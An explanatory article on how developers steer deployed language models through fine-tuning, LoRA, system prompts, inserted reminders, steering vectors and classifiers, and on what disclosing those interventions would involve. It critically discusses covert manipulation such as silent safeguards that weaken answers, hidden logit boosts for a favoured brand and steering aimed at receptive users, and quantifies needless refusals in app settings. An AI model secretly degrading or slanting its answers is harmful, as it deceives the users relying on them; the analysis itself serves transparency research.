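# Disclosing how AI developers steer their models: model cards, fine-tuning, system prompts and hidden safeguards

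## How a developer shapes what a deployed model says

A large language model is a computer program trained to produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. After this initial training, companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, train the model further, place instructions ahead of whatever the user types, run filters alongside it, and can alter its internal calculations while it is answering. A developer intervention is any step the maker of a model takes, in training or in operation, to change how the model answers. Users see little of these interventions, which differ a good deal in who can make them, how quickly the maker can change them, how many requests they affect and what trace they leave.

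A model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *BoRA* (2024) uses a formal definition in which the model assigns a probability to each possible next token given the tokens before it. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights, or parameters, are set during training and stay the same from one request to the next. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion of them. Activations are temporary numbers that the model computes from each text as it passes through a stack of layers. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the standard name "residual stream" for the representation that passes from layer to layer. A developer can therefore change the weights, the input text or the activations. It can also leave the model as it is and control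 which requests reach it and which answers come back.

### Fine-tuning

Pretraining, the main stage of training, uses an enormous body of text and produces a model that continues documents plausibly. Fine-tuning trains that model further, on far less data, to change its behaviour.

The simplest form of fine-tuning uses examples. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes how the developer collects pairs of an input x and a wanted output y, then adjusts the weights in small steps to raise the sum of log P(token | x and the earlier tokens of y) over the tokens of y. Suppose x is an angry complaint and the wanted reply opens with "Sorry". If training raises the probability of "Sorry" from 0.1 to 0.5, its logarithm rises from −2.3 to −0.7. The weights shift until an apology is the likely continuation, without anyone writing a rule about apologising, and the shift usually carries over to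 similar complaints outside the examples.

Ideal answers are slow to write, and people find it easier to pick the better of two. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists preference selection among the tasks of the company's crowd workers. (A system card is a long document, published with a model, that describes its tests, limits and safeguards.) Developers commonly use such choices to train a second model that scores answers, so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people will pick. The usual formula, 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance of being picked when the gap is one point. The developer then trains the main model to produce answers that score highly.

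That last step is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The grader may be a scoring model like the one above, a program that checks whether code runs, or another language model applying a written policy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company's models learn to reason before they answer through reinforcement learning, and that this reasoning helps them follow OpenAI's guidelines and policies. OpenAI also built restrictions for users under 18 into Astra's post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Anthropic says its post-training aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour matches the values in Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how it wants the model to act.

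Fine-tuning requires access to the weights. Only the developer and customers of its fine-tuning service can fine-tune a closed model, but anyone with enough hardware can download and fine-tune an open-weight model. Fine-tuning takes longer to change than any other intervention because each new round needs data, computing time and tests. New weights affect every request once they go live, though they can contain behaviour that only some users encounter. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra with an adjustable refusal boundary that it can make more conservative for users flagged as potentially high risk. Users may see a new version name when the weights change. Otherwise, they can detect the change only by comparing the model's answers with ones that someone saved earlier.

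### Parameter-efficient fine-tuning

Retraining all the weights of a large model is expensive, and every retrained copy is as big as the original. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) trains a small set of added or selected weights and leaves the rest fixed. The best-known method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues developed at Microsoft.

Much of a model's work consists of multiplying a list of numbers by a grid of weights, a matrix W. LoRA freezes W and adds a correction to it:

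W′ = W + BA

Here B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one, and training adjusts only these two. B starts at zero, so the model begins exactly as it was. *BLoB* (2024) gives typical sizes of 4,096 by 4,096 for a matrix in an attention layer (the part of the model that relates tokens to one another) and 8 for the rank, which is the width of B and the height of A. Full fine-tuning would adjust 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers in that matrix. B and A each hold 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 numbers, so LoRA trains 65,536, or about 0.4% as many.

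The product of B and A is still a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so the correction can change every weight in W. But it can't change them all independently, because each row of the correction must be a weighted sum of the same eight rows. Hu and colleagues conjectured that the changes required for fine-tuning are simple enough to fit this constraint. On the models they tested, including GPT-3, LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning or better. For GPT-3, they corrected only two kinds of attention matrix, at rank 4, which shrank the file for one customised version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

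When the model goes into service, the developer can add BA into W once. The merged model runs exactly as fast as before, so users can't detect the correction by looking for a delay. Earlier "adapter" methods added extra layers to the network, and Hu and colleagues measured delays of 20% to 30% on GPT-2 with short single inputs. To replace one correction with another, the developer subtracts BA and adds a different product. The developer can also keep several corrections unmerged and select one for each request, though this is somewhat slower. PEFT can therefore affect all users or only some, and although a correction takes time to train, switching it on or off takes hardly any. As with ordinary fine-tuning, anyone who holds the weights can do this. For open models, they may not even need to train a correction, since *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes a growing public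 supply of ready-made ones.

### System prompts

A system prompt steers a model through text, without changing its weights. It is a set of instructions that the developer, or a business building a product on the model, places before the user's first message. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a system prompt that tells the model not to generate copyrighted content. When a user then asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi, the instruction takes precedence and the model refuses.

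A language model learns that precedence through fine-tuning. The system prompt and the user's message reach it as one run of tokens, with markers between them, and nothing in the model's arithmetic forces it to put the system prompt first. OpenAI tests whether the precedence holds by having simulated users try to override higher-priority instructions, and reports that Astra resists them 99.99% of the time.

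A system prompt applies to every conversation in the product that uses it, but not outside that product. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's web, desktop and mobile apps start each conversation with one, but updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, the interface through which programs use the model. The same model can therefore behave differently in the apps and through the API. The prompt also varies within the apps. The programmer Simon Willison published a conversation in which Claude described its core prompt as only the first layer, with more blocks for memory, web search and other features depending on what the user has enabled. A model's account of its own context is weak evidence by itself, but this one fits Anthropic's statement that it uses several versions of the prompt.

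System prompts are attractive mainly because they are quick to change. A developer can edit one at any moment, and the next conversation will use the new text. When Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some discussions of suicide and self-harm less well than earlier models, it largely dealt with the problem by updating the prompt for its chat service and left fixes in training to future releases. Anthropic also reports that, in tests of a later version, Mythos 5.1, the safety instructions in the prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Users do not see the prompt or the edits to it. They may notice a new manner or a new refusal but, as Neumann and colleagues point out, are likely to attribute it to the nature of the model.

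### Prompt modification

A developer can also add text to a single request, or change the text already in it. Suppose a user types "How do pin tumbler locks work?" and software between the app and the model adds a sentence asking for a general explanation without instructions for opening a lock. The model receives both sentences, but the user sees only the original question and a rather general answer.

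Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the system prompt for one of its models, lists six such insertions in use as of November 2026. They include a cyber warning, an ethics reminder and a reminder for long conversations, and Anthropic may send them when a classifier fires or another condition is met. Anthropic appends the long-conversation reminder to the user's message to help the model keep following its instructions as the exchange grows. Because a user could type a fake reminder in the same place, the prompt tells Claude to be wary of tagged text in the user's turn and adds that Anthropic will never send a reminder that loosens the model's restrictions.

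Whoever runs the service can modify prompts in this way, including a business that has no access to the weights. The inserted text is as easy to change as a system prompt, but it is harder to spot because it affects only the requests that trigger it. Two people can ask the same model nearly the same question on the same day and get answers in different tones, without either being shown why.

### Steering vectors

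Steering acts later, on the activations, once the text has gone in. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a steering vector as a small offset to the model's internal representations. The basic rule, in the notation of *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) slightly simplified, is

h′ = h + αv

where h is the list of activations at some layer, v is the steering vector, a list of the same length, and α is a number that sets the strength.

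Real activations have thousands of numbers for each token, but this example uses two. Suppose that at a certain layer the activations average (4, 1) over formal letters and (1, 5) over casual ones. The difference is (3, −4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, −0.8). When a user asks for a note to a colleague, the activations at that layer are h = (1, 2). Suppose also that the rest of the model uses the first number as a score for ending with "Sincerely" and the second as a score for "Cheers". The formula given earlier for score gaps then gives "Sincerely" a probability of about 27%. Adding αv to h changes this probability without changing the weights or the prompt. With α = 1 the activations become (1.6, 1.2) and the probability rises to 60%. With α = 5 they become (4, −2) and it exceeds 99%, while with α = −1 they become (0.4, 2.8) and it falls to 8%.

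Researchers build real vectors in much the same way. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) took the average activations for one class of responses, subtracted the average for the others, scaled the result to unit length to get v, and added αv at layer 40 for every token. The second half of the network then processed the shifted activations. The model always chose its most probable token, which removed chance from the comparison, and a run with α = 0 served as the control.

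How well steering works is less settled. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, it amplifies or suppresses what a model can already do and is not meant to add new knowledge. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) surveys earlier work that found steering fragile and very sensitive to its strength, α, so a value that suits one input often works badly for another. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that plain prompting often beat existing steering methods in large comparisons, though the paper's own more flexible variant outdid prompting on two small open models. A developer might still prefer steering because it adds no text to the model's input, which leaves no instruction for a user to extract.

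Only someone who runs the model and has access to its activations can steer it, which rules out ordinary API customers. An operator with that access can set the steering strength, α, for all traffic or for one request, and return it to zero immediately. Steering too strongly may produce odd or broken prose, but users can't notice moderate steering without an unsteered answer for comparison. System-card text quoted by Willison (2026) shows that Anthropic launched one model in June 2026 with silent safeguards of this general sort.

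### Classifiers, refusal and fallback

A classifier is a separate model, or a simple calculation on the main model's activations, that flags requests or answers of a given kind. It determines whether the user gets the main model's answer, without changing how that model works.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage system. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations, screens all traffic. With the toy numbers above, weights of (0.6, −0.8) on the activations (1, 2) give 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, and the system would flag the exchange if that sum passed a threshold. The probe measures how far the activations already lie along a direction, whereas steering pushes them along it. Since the main model has already computed the activations, the check takes almost no extra computation. Flagged exchanges then go to a stronger classifier, which examines the request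 and the answer together. The full system added about 1% to compute, compared with 23.7% for Anthropic's first version, and in a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5 it refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

A flag may lead to a refusal or a fallback, in which a different and usually less capable model answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most of the company's apps currently send flagged cybersecurity queries to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology queries to Claude Opus 5. Developers also switch between models for reasons other than safety. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5, it explained that a router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on factors such as the difficulty of the question and the tools it needed.

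Any business can put its own classifier around a model, but a probe needs access to the model's activations. Moving a threshold is quick, but changing what the classifier recognises takes longer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes several weeks of rewriting the classifier's rules, producing new training data and retraining, after which biology fallbacks in the company's tests fell by about 85%. The classifier scores every request and changes the outcome of only a few.

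It is also the intervention most likely to leave a visible trace. In the apps, Anthropic tells the user which model handled a rerouted query. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes an API response with the stop reason "refusal" and, in most cases, a category such as "cyber" or "bio" that identifies the classifier responsible. Anthropic distinguishes these classifier blocks from cases where the main model declines a request because of its training. For outside testers, Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, records which model produced each answer, according to the institute's *Fallbacks*.

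### One request through the layers

Suppose a biology student opens the Claude app, selects Claude Fable 5.2 and asks how bird flu viruses adapt to people. Pretraining and fine-tuning have already fixed the model's weights, along with any low-rank correction that Anthropic has merged into them. The app puts the system prompt first, with blocks for the features she has turned on, followed by her question. If the conditions for a reminder are met, its text goes in beside the question. The model converts all of this into activations, layer by layer, and a developer that used steering would add its vector at this stage. In this case the probe's sum passes the threshold, and the second-stage classifier labels the question as virology, a field in which Anthropic regards many requests as open to both good and harmful use. The request goes to Claude Opus 5, and she sees a notice saying so.

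Much of the process starts again because Opus 5 has its own weights and system prompt. In that prompt, Anthropic tells the model that the user may have selected Fable and been switched to Opus by the safeguards. It also supplies a passage from its blog for explaining the switch, which says that such safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. If she asks why Opus is answering, the reply will draw on text that she has not seen.

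If the student asked the same question through the API, the app's system prompt would be absent. Unless she had set up a fallback, she would get a refusal in the category "bio", and Anthropic would charge her for it under its published billing rules. With a fallback, the second model would answer, and a marker in the response would show where the handover took place. For about an hour afterwards, further questions in that conversation could go straight to the second model. Those answers would have no marker, so she would have to check the model name and the usage record to see which model had produced them.

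## What it means to disclose an intervention

A developer can disclose an intervention in part. In the lock example above, software adds a sentence that asks the model for a general explanation only. The developer could reveal six different things about that sentence:

- its existence: the company adds text to some users' requests;
- its purpose, which here is to avoid helping burglars;
- its content, meaning the exact words (for other interventions, the training data, the steering vector or the classifier's rules);
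- its trigger and frequency: the conditions under which the software adds the sentence, and the share of requests it affects;
- its measured effect, such as how often answers contain opening instructions with the sentence and without it, and how many harmless questions get a worse answer;
- notice in use, a message telling this user that the sentence affected this answer.

The text of a system prompt is not a reliable guide to what the model will do, although its plain language can make it seem like one. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, reviewed 287 papers on such instructions and found contradictory claims about what they achieve. They warn that a rule about the text of a prompt does not guarantee the model's behaviour. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) tested whether conversational models admit to being AI when someone asks. An explicit instruction to do so helped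 only moderately. With models from the voice-AI company Hume, it raised the rate of admission for typed questions but hardly changed it for spoken ones. In role-play, a longer description of the character made admissions rarer even when it included no instruction about how to answer such questions, so someone who read the prompt would have had little reason to predict the effect.

A measured effect also doesn't reveal the intervention behind it. Suppose a model recommends brands A and B with a probability of 50% each, and its developer wants 80% for A. The developer could retrain the model. It could also leave the weights alone and, just before the software picks a token, add ln(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.47 to A's score and ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ −0.92 to B's. This multiplies A's probability by 1.6 and B's by 0.4, which gives 80% and 20%. Users see the same split either way. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial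 Layer*, proves that this kind of adjustment can produce any set of probabilities over tokens the original model could have chosen. Outsiders who see only the answers can establish that a model favours brand A, but however many answers they collect, they can't tell which part of the system is responsible. Camargo presents secret adjustment as a possibility and has no evidence that any major developer does it.

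### Four audiences

A developer can make each of the six disclosures to the affected user, the public, an outside auditor or a regulator. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US standards agency's guidance on AI risk, recommends tailoring the information to the recipient's role and knowledge.

Affected users need to know that the developer intervened in their own request, and enough about the trigger to respond. In the survey by Neumann and colleagues, 89% of 109 participants wanted some transparency about system prompts, but only 27% preferred the full text and 23% preferred a summary. About 60% wanted the information at first use, and 55% wanted it when the system changed. Participants tended to choose summaries for the start of a chat and the complete prompt for the settings page. The sample was small, and people may read less than they say they want.

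A business that builds a product on another company's model is also an affected user. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, OpenAI may insert system messages into API requests, and the businesses sending those requests may not know about the messages. A business that doesn't know about them cannot disclose them to its own customers.

Publication reaches the largest audience, including researchers and journalists but also competitors and attackers. An auditor can examine sensitive content under a duty of confidentiality and report only a verdict. *AISPA* (2026) proposes this for system prompts. Developers would submit their prompts before launch, independent auditors would check them for manipulation, conflicts of interest, safety and fairness, and anyone could look up whether a product had passed. A regulator could use the same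 verdict, and may also have the legal power to demand the material behind it.

The auditor must still check whether the deployed system is the one it examined. Camargo suggests that developers publish a manifest of hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the weights, the system prompt, the steering rules and other parts. Changing any part changes its hash, so the auditor could detect a substitution without the developer making the contents public. Matching hashes would confirm that the declared system was running but would be no evidence that its rules were fair.

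### Three partial disclosures

The table applies this scheme to three hard cases. In each, auditors and regulators receive nothing beyond what the developer publishes.

| What the developer could reveal | Published prompt that omits the tool instructions | Safeguard described in a long public document but never signalled in use | Router that names the substitute model but not the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
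| Existence | To the public, for the printed part only | To the public | To the affected user |
| Purpose | To the public, as far as the text shows it | To the public | To nobody |
| Content | To the public, in part | To nobody, beyond the general method | To the affected user, as the substitute's name |
| Trigger and frequency | To the public: every conversation in the product | To the public, as a subject area and an estimated share | To nobody |
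| Measured effect | To nobody | To nobody | To nobody |
| Notice in use | No | No | Yes |

Tool instructions cover matters such as when to search the web and which sources to prefer, so they may determine whether a model checks the news before it answers a question about an election. OpenAI places the list of tools and their documentation in the same kinds of message as its other instructions. Someone reading a prompt published without the tool instructions may not know that anything is missing, which is more serious than not seeing them. *ReaLLM*, a short student paper by HassanNejad, asks how users could verify that a published prompt is complete, and suggests that partial disclosure could be worse than none. That seems right where the developer presents an extract as the whole. One line saying that the company has left out the tool instructions would remove most of the harm without revealing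 their content.

When a document discloses a safeguard but nothing signals its use in a given answer, users can't tell which answers it affected. Suppose the safeguard weakens 5% of answers in some field of engineering, and an engineer who has read the document asks 1,000 questions in that field. She can expect about 50 weakened answers but doesn't know which they are, so she must either distrust all 1,000 or ignore the warning. Users who haven't read the document don't know that any answers are weakened. Anthropic's silent safeguards, described in the passage Willison quoted, worked this way at launch.

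A close parallel is shadow banning, in which a social media platform makes a user's posts less visible in a way the user cannot detect. Leerssen (2023), in *An end to shadow banning?*, observes that platforms admit to reducing visibility as a general policy but ignore or only partly answer complaints about particular cases. He distinguishes unexplained sanctions, which are hard to appeal, from secret ones, which people can hardly resist at all. For example, until 2018 creators usually could not tell which of their videos YouTube had barred from earning advertising revenue. When YouTube began to show each video's status, creators found what they saw as inconsistency and discrimination, criticised the company publicly, and in some cases moved to other platforms or sources of income. Leerssen therefore recommends separating notice from explanation and appeal, since notice can still be valuable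 where a full explanation would cost too much or help people evade the rules.

The router shows the user which model answered but not why that model was chosen. She can discount the answer or take the question elsewhere. But she cannot tell whether the cause was her topic, a single word, her account history or a shortage of computing power, so she does not know whether rephrasing would help or what to complain about. A developer can give her a rough reason without revealing much about the classifier's exact rules by naming a broad category, as Anthropic's API does when it labels a refusal "bio".

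### Explanations, weights and labels

Developers and researchers also use "transparency" for three practices that do not disclose interventions.

Explaining why a network produced a particular output is a largely unsolved scientific problem. NIST distinguishes transparency (what happened in a system) from explainability (how it happened) and interpretability (why). A developer can state that its staff added a certain vector at layer 40 with strength 5, even if nobody understands how the later layers turned that shift into a politer sentence. Measuring the effect takes experiments, but the rest of disclosure mostly requires good records, so the difficulty of explaining neural networks is a poor reason not to disclose.

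A developer that releases a model's weights publishes the result of training, but not its aims, the training examples or the instructions to the graders. If the developer has merged a low-rank correction into the weights, an outsider who has only the merged matrix cannot separate the correction from the original weights. The weights also do not include the system prompt or filters that a hosting company adds. They do help with testing, because an auditor can run the released model privately and compare its answers with those of the hosted service. Different answers would show that the systems differ, though the cause could be a prompt, a filter, a steering rule or a different version of the model.

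Labels and watermarks identify content as AI-made. From a label on a product recommendation, the reader learns that a machine wrote it, but not that the machine's owner favoured a particular brand. Some watermarks are themselves interventions. In one scheme that Camargo describes, the software splits the vocabulary into two sets by a pseudorandom rule and makes tokens from one set slightly more likely, so that a detector can later find the excess. This slightly changes the wording of every answer, with no sign visible to the user.

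A behaviour specification such as OpenAI's Model Spec comes closer to disclosure because it reveals an intervention's purpose. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Spec as "an interface, not an implementation" and says it covers the model rather than the whole product. The Spec therefore leaves out most of the content and triggers. Alongside that article, OpenAI published a set of tests that measure how far its models comply with the Spec, which provide some information about effect.

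### Which interventions call for disclosure

All post-training shapes behaviour, so a duty to disclose whatever changes a model's answers would cover nearly everything its developer does. There is also no neutral model to measure changes against, since a model that has only been pretrained may follow a question with more questions instead of answering it.

Leerssen meets the same difficulty in the ranking of posts, where every post must have some position and none is neutral. He takes the platform's ordinary relevance score as the baseline and counts later, targeted reductions as sanctions. Facebook's system, for example, gathers candidate posts, scores them for relevance, and then lowers the scores of posts that its classifiers flag as spam or otherwise objectionable, and only this last step would count as a sanction. Leerssen concedes that this approach misses a good deal. Facebook once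 slowed the spread of disinformation by cutting the weight of the "Angry" reaction to zero, which changed the relevance score itself rather than lowering scores afterward. He also warns that platforms may move their most controversial measures outside the legal definition of a sanction.

The equivalent rule for language models would exempt training and cover whatever the developer adds while the model runs. Camargo's proof suggests that a developer could avoid the rule by using a model with different weights that produces the same probabilities with nothing added. Where an intervention occurs in the system is therefore a poor test. Better criteria would be based on its effect on people, and three are plausible.

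One criterion for disclosure is whether an intervention departs from what users reasonably expect. Nobody is surprised that a model is trained to apologise to angry customers, but almost everyone would be surprised by a model that appears to do its best while a hidden instruction weakens its work. Published specifications help because, as OpenAI points out, they let people tell a bug from a feature. But developers can influence expectations. If a sentence deep in a long document were enough to make an intervention "expected", an unsignalled safeguard mentioned there would count as expected. A cynical public also expects a good deal of manipulation. One participant in the survey by Neumann and colleagues believed that companies may try to make AI give answers that benefit them, and that belief would hardly excuse a company for doing so. The criterion works only if "reasonably" refers to what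 users are entitled to expect, even if they have come to fear worse.

Another possible criterion is whether the intervention matters to users' decisions. The US legal test of deception includes both this and reasonable expectation. A paid preference for one brand meets this criterion, unlike an instruction to use fewer bullet points. Some survey participants similarly wanted to see system prompts when an answer bears on legal, medical or financial choices, but cared less about routine requests. But a developer rarely knows what a user will do with an answer. An instruction to be brief is harmless in a film review but may be dangerous if it leads the model to omit a drug's side effects. Small effects also add up, as Camargo notes. A policy that raised one product's chance of recommendation from 50% to 51% would hardly affect any single buyer, but it would produce about a million extra recommendations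 over 100 million requests. A developer should therefore judge importance across all users as well as for each one.

The last possible criterion is that the intervention applies only to selected people or topics. Selection makes an intervention harder to discover, because general tests may never trigger it and most users have nothing unusual to report. It also allows finer control, as in a hypothetical system Camargo describes that steers more strongly when a user seems receptive to the message. Used alone, though, this criterion would require developers to disclose that a model answers in French when the user writes in French, which needs no announcement. It would also exempt an instruction to flatter every user, which should be disclosed.

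The most workable rule combines the three. A developer should disclose an intervention if it departs from what users are entitled to expect and matters to their decisions, alone or combined with other interventions. The form of disclosure depends on whether the intervention is selective. If a developer trains a model to give everyone shorter answers to save money, a prominent public statement is enough, since users would soon stop reading a notice attached to every reply. The sentence added to the lock question affects only some requests, and a locksmith could easily mistake the vague answer for the best the model can do, so she needs a notice when she receives it.

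OpenAI has similarly promised further transparency in its own consumer products when it adapts a model's behaviour "in significant ways", for instance through system messages or because of local laws, and especially where fundamental rights are at stake. It encourages businesses that use its API to do the same but does not require it. OpenAI decides which adaptations are significant, and outsiders could check its judgment only if they also had a list of the ones it considered too minor to mention.

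## What model cards and system cards reveal about steering

### From model cards to system cards

The model card began as a short form for systems much simpler than a chatbot. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish one with each trained model. The card has nine headings: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, test data, training data, numerical results, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Under "factors", the developer lists the groups of people and the conditions that could affect how well the model works. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) describes the intended card as a page or two long, with test results for separate cultural and demographic groups and for combinations of them. A reader could then spot a model that worked well on average but badly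 for some people.

According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), the two worked examples in the original model card proposal were a model that detects smiles and one that detects toxic text. A smile detector has no system prompt, so there was little reason for the form to cover one. Two of its items touch on developer interventions. Under "model details" the developer describes the training algorithms and any "fairness constraints or other applied approaches", and *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists "mitigations" among the five topics under "ethical considerations". Either item could cover fine-tuning, but neither calls for the text of a system prompt or the rules of a filter. A template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) still uses the headings "ethical considerations" and "caveats and recommendations", and has the developer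 explain how they reduced risks during development.

A chatbot's answers depend on the product around the model as well as on its weights, so developers moved to the longer system card. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023, and system cards have since grown much larger. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 runs to 319 pages. Most of those pages describe what the model can do and how it behaves in tests, and far fewer describe how Anthropic shaped it.

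### The card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 to vetted partners and offers Fable 5, which has extra safeguards, to everyone. The card therefore describes one model under two sets of interventions.

Training gets the least explanation. Anthropic devotes two paragraphs to its data and web crawler but one sentence to post-training, which it describes as "substantial" and aimed at the values in Claude's constitution. That sentence omits which behaviours the graders rewarded, what examples the company used and what it changed since the previous model. Later sections examine training for signs of trouble, such as whether the model becomes more aware of its graders as training proceeds.

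Anthropic describes the classifiers in more detail. It names the subjects that trigger the new ones: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. It also says what happens after a trigger in each product. The apps show notices, the API returns refusal codes, and some Claude interfaces automatically switch models and record each switch in the session. Customers can't turn this switching off. Anthropic adds that it prioritized robustness and coverage to launch sooner and would work on precision afterwards, which implies that it expected the classifiers to catch a fair number of harmless requests.

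The card also reveals a good deal about the system prompt without reproducing it. In tests about illegal drugs, the model tended to give specific guidance on use when it judged that the user would take them regardless. Before launch, Anthropic changed Fable's default prompt so that the model declines to give doses, timing or combinations, even when the user presents the request as harm reduction, but still gives immediately life-saving information. The prompt also directs people with eating disorders to a working helpline, because the model may otherwise recommend one that has closed. Businesses that use the model through the API get neither instruction unless they add it themselves.

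The card's most useful evidence about these interventions comes from tests that Anthropic ran both through the API with no system prompt and in the configuration of its consumer app. The general single-message tests use requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. For long conversations, Anthropic's policy experts write a user persona with goals and tactics, which a Claude model then plays. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout.

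| Test of Claude Fable 5 | API, no system prompt | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, single message: harmless responses | 96.94% (±0.21) | 98.51% (±0.14) |
| Sensitive but harmless requests, single message: refusals | 0.01% (±0.01) | 0.49% (±0.07) |
| Suicide and self-harm, single risky message: harmless responses | 99.34% (±0.30) | 99.95% (±0.09) |
| Suicide and self-harm, long conversation: appropriate responses | 58% (±14) | 96% (±6) |
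| Child safety, long conversation: appropriate responses | 88% (±5) | 96% (±3) |
| Disordered eating, single risky message: harmless responses | 97.88% (±0.67) | 99.67% (±0.25) |

### Reading the paired results

The model is more cautious in the app than through the API. Out of 10,000 harmful requests like those in the general test, about 306 would get a harmful answer through the API and 149 in the app. Out of 10,000 sensitive but harmless requests, the model would refuse about 1 through the API and 49 in the app. The app's configuration therefore prevents 157 harmful answers per 10,000 harmful requests and adds 48 needless refusals per 10,000 harmless ones. If users send more than about 3.3 such harmless requests for every harmful one (157 ÷ 48), the added refusals outnumber the harmful answers prevented. The configuration may still be worthwhile, since a harmful answer can do far more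 damage than a refusal. Judging that would require knowing the mix of real requests, which the test results do not show.

The largest gap is in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, a weakness that Anthropic mostly handled by editing the prompt. The margins of error suggest that the company ran about 50 test conversations in each setting. If so, about 29 went well through the API and 48 in the app. The percentages are imprecise, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference. A card that reported only single-message tests would not have shown the problem, because the model scored above 99% on those in both settings.

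Anthropic also says the new instructions made the model less likely to suggest substitutes for self-harm, which is clinically contested advice, or to attach a diagnosis the user had not mentioned. They only partly stopped it from endorsing a user's decision to avoid professional help. They had less effect on its tendency to validate self-harm as an effective way of coping, which Anthropic may address in training. This breakdown is more informative about steering than the jump from 58% to 96% because it links specific edits to their results, including one that worked poorly.

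Results from only the API or only the app can mislead. Among the three models that Anthropic tested in both settings, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on harmful requests through the API, with 97.71% harmless responses, ahead of Opus 4.8 with 97.46% and Fable 5 with 96.94%. In the app, Opus led with 98.79%, followed by Fable with 98.51% and Sonnet with 98.29%. A business that used the app results to choose a model for its own product would have picked the wrong one by this measure. All three models did better in the app on this test, but in long conversations about child safety, Sonnet scored 92% through the API and only 85% in the app.

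The pairs do not show which intervention caused the difference. In the app tests, Anthropic had classifiers and model switching active as well as a near-final version of the prompt, so Opus 4.8 may have written some of the answers that count towards Fable's score. It is also unclear from the description whether the classifiers were on for Fable's API results. To separate the effects, Anthropic would have to publish four results: with neither intervention, with the prompt alone, with the classifiers alone, and with both. For example, if the prompt alone cut harmful answers from 3.06% to 1.60% and the classifiers then cut them to 1.49%, the published pair would be the same as if the classifiers had caused most of the drop. For self-harm, the prompt is the more likely cause, since the new classifiers cover other subjects and Anthropic credits the prompt.

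Readers also can't infer the wording of the instructions from the scores. Depending on what the rubric rewards, many different instructions could raise a score from 58% to 96%, including some that make the model warmer and some that make it give every distressed user a telephone number. Anthropic's qualitative notes narrow the possibilities, but readers would still need the text to know what the model was told.

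The figures also go out of date. Anthropic calls them a snapshot of early June 2026 and says it updates prompts and classifiers on a different schedule from its models. When it later retrained the biology classifier, for instance, it changed the app without changing the model's weights. The card has a changelog, but most of the entries, from June 11 and June 25, correct the document, including one that changes the summary of alignment risk from "low" to "very low". Only one group of entries records a change to the service. Two days after launch, Anthropic replaced a safeguard that users could not see with one that openly switches models. Readers cannot assume that a later edit to the prompt would appear in the changelog.

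Anthropic tested political even-handedness only with its public system prompt, which tells Claude to engage even-handedly. The test used 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing ideological positions on 150 topics, and a Claude model graded whether the answers showed comparable depth and quality. Fable 5 offered opposing perspectives 70% of the time and refused more often than other recent models, mainly when the user wanted a one-sided essay or asked Claude to endorse a political position. Without results for the model running without the prompt, readers can't tell how much of this behavior comes from training and how much from the prompt. This matters more here than in most of the other tests, because people disagree about what a fair answer looks like, and a business that leaves out the instruction has no figure for how even-handed Claude will be with its customers.

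### OpenAI's comparisons

OpenAI published a comparison between the launch version of o3, a 2025 reasoning model, and a "helpful-only" version that had not been trained to refuse. This comparison shows what safety training changes, while Anthropic's pairs show what the app changes. According to the *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models compiled for an annual index of openness, OpenAI trained o3 to put system instructions above those from developers and users, to refuse to identify people in photographs, and to refuse high-risk biology requests while still answering ordinary ones. That is considerably more specific than Anthropic's one sentence on Fable's post-training. The assessors gave OpenAI credit for measuring the effect but noted that it had shown only the combined result of its refusal and monitoring layers, without testing each kind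 of training separately. Anthropic's comparisons also show only a combined effect.

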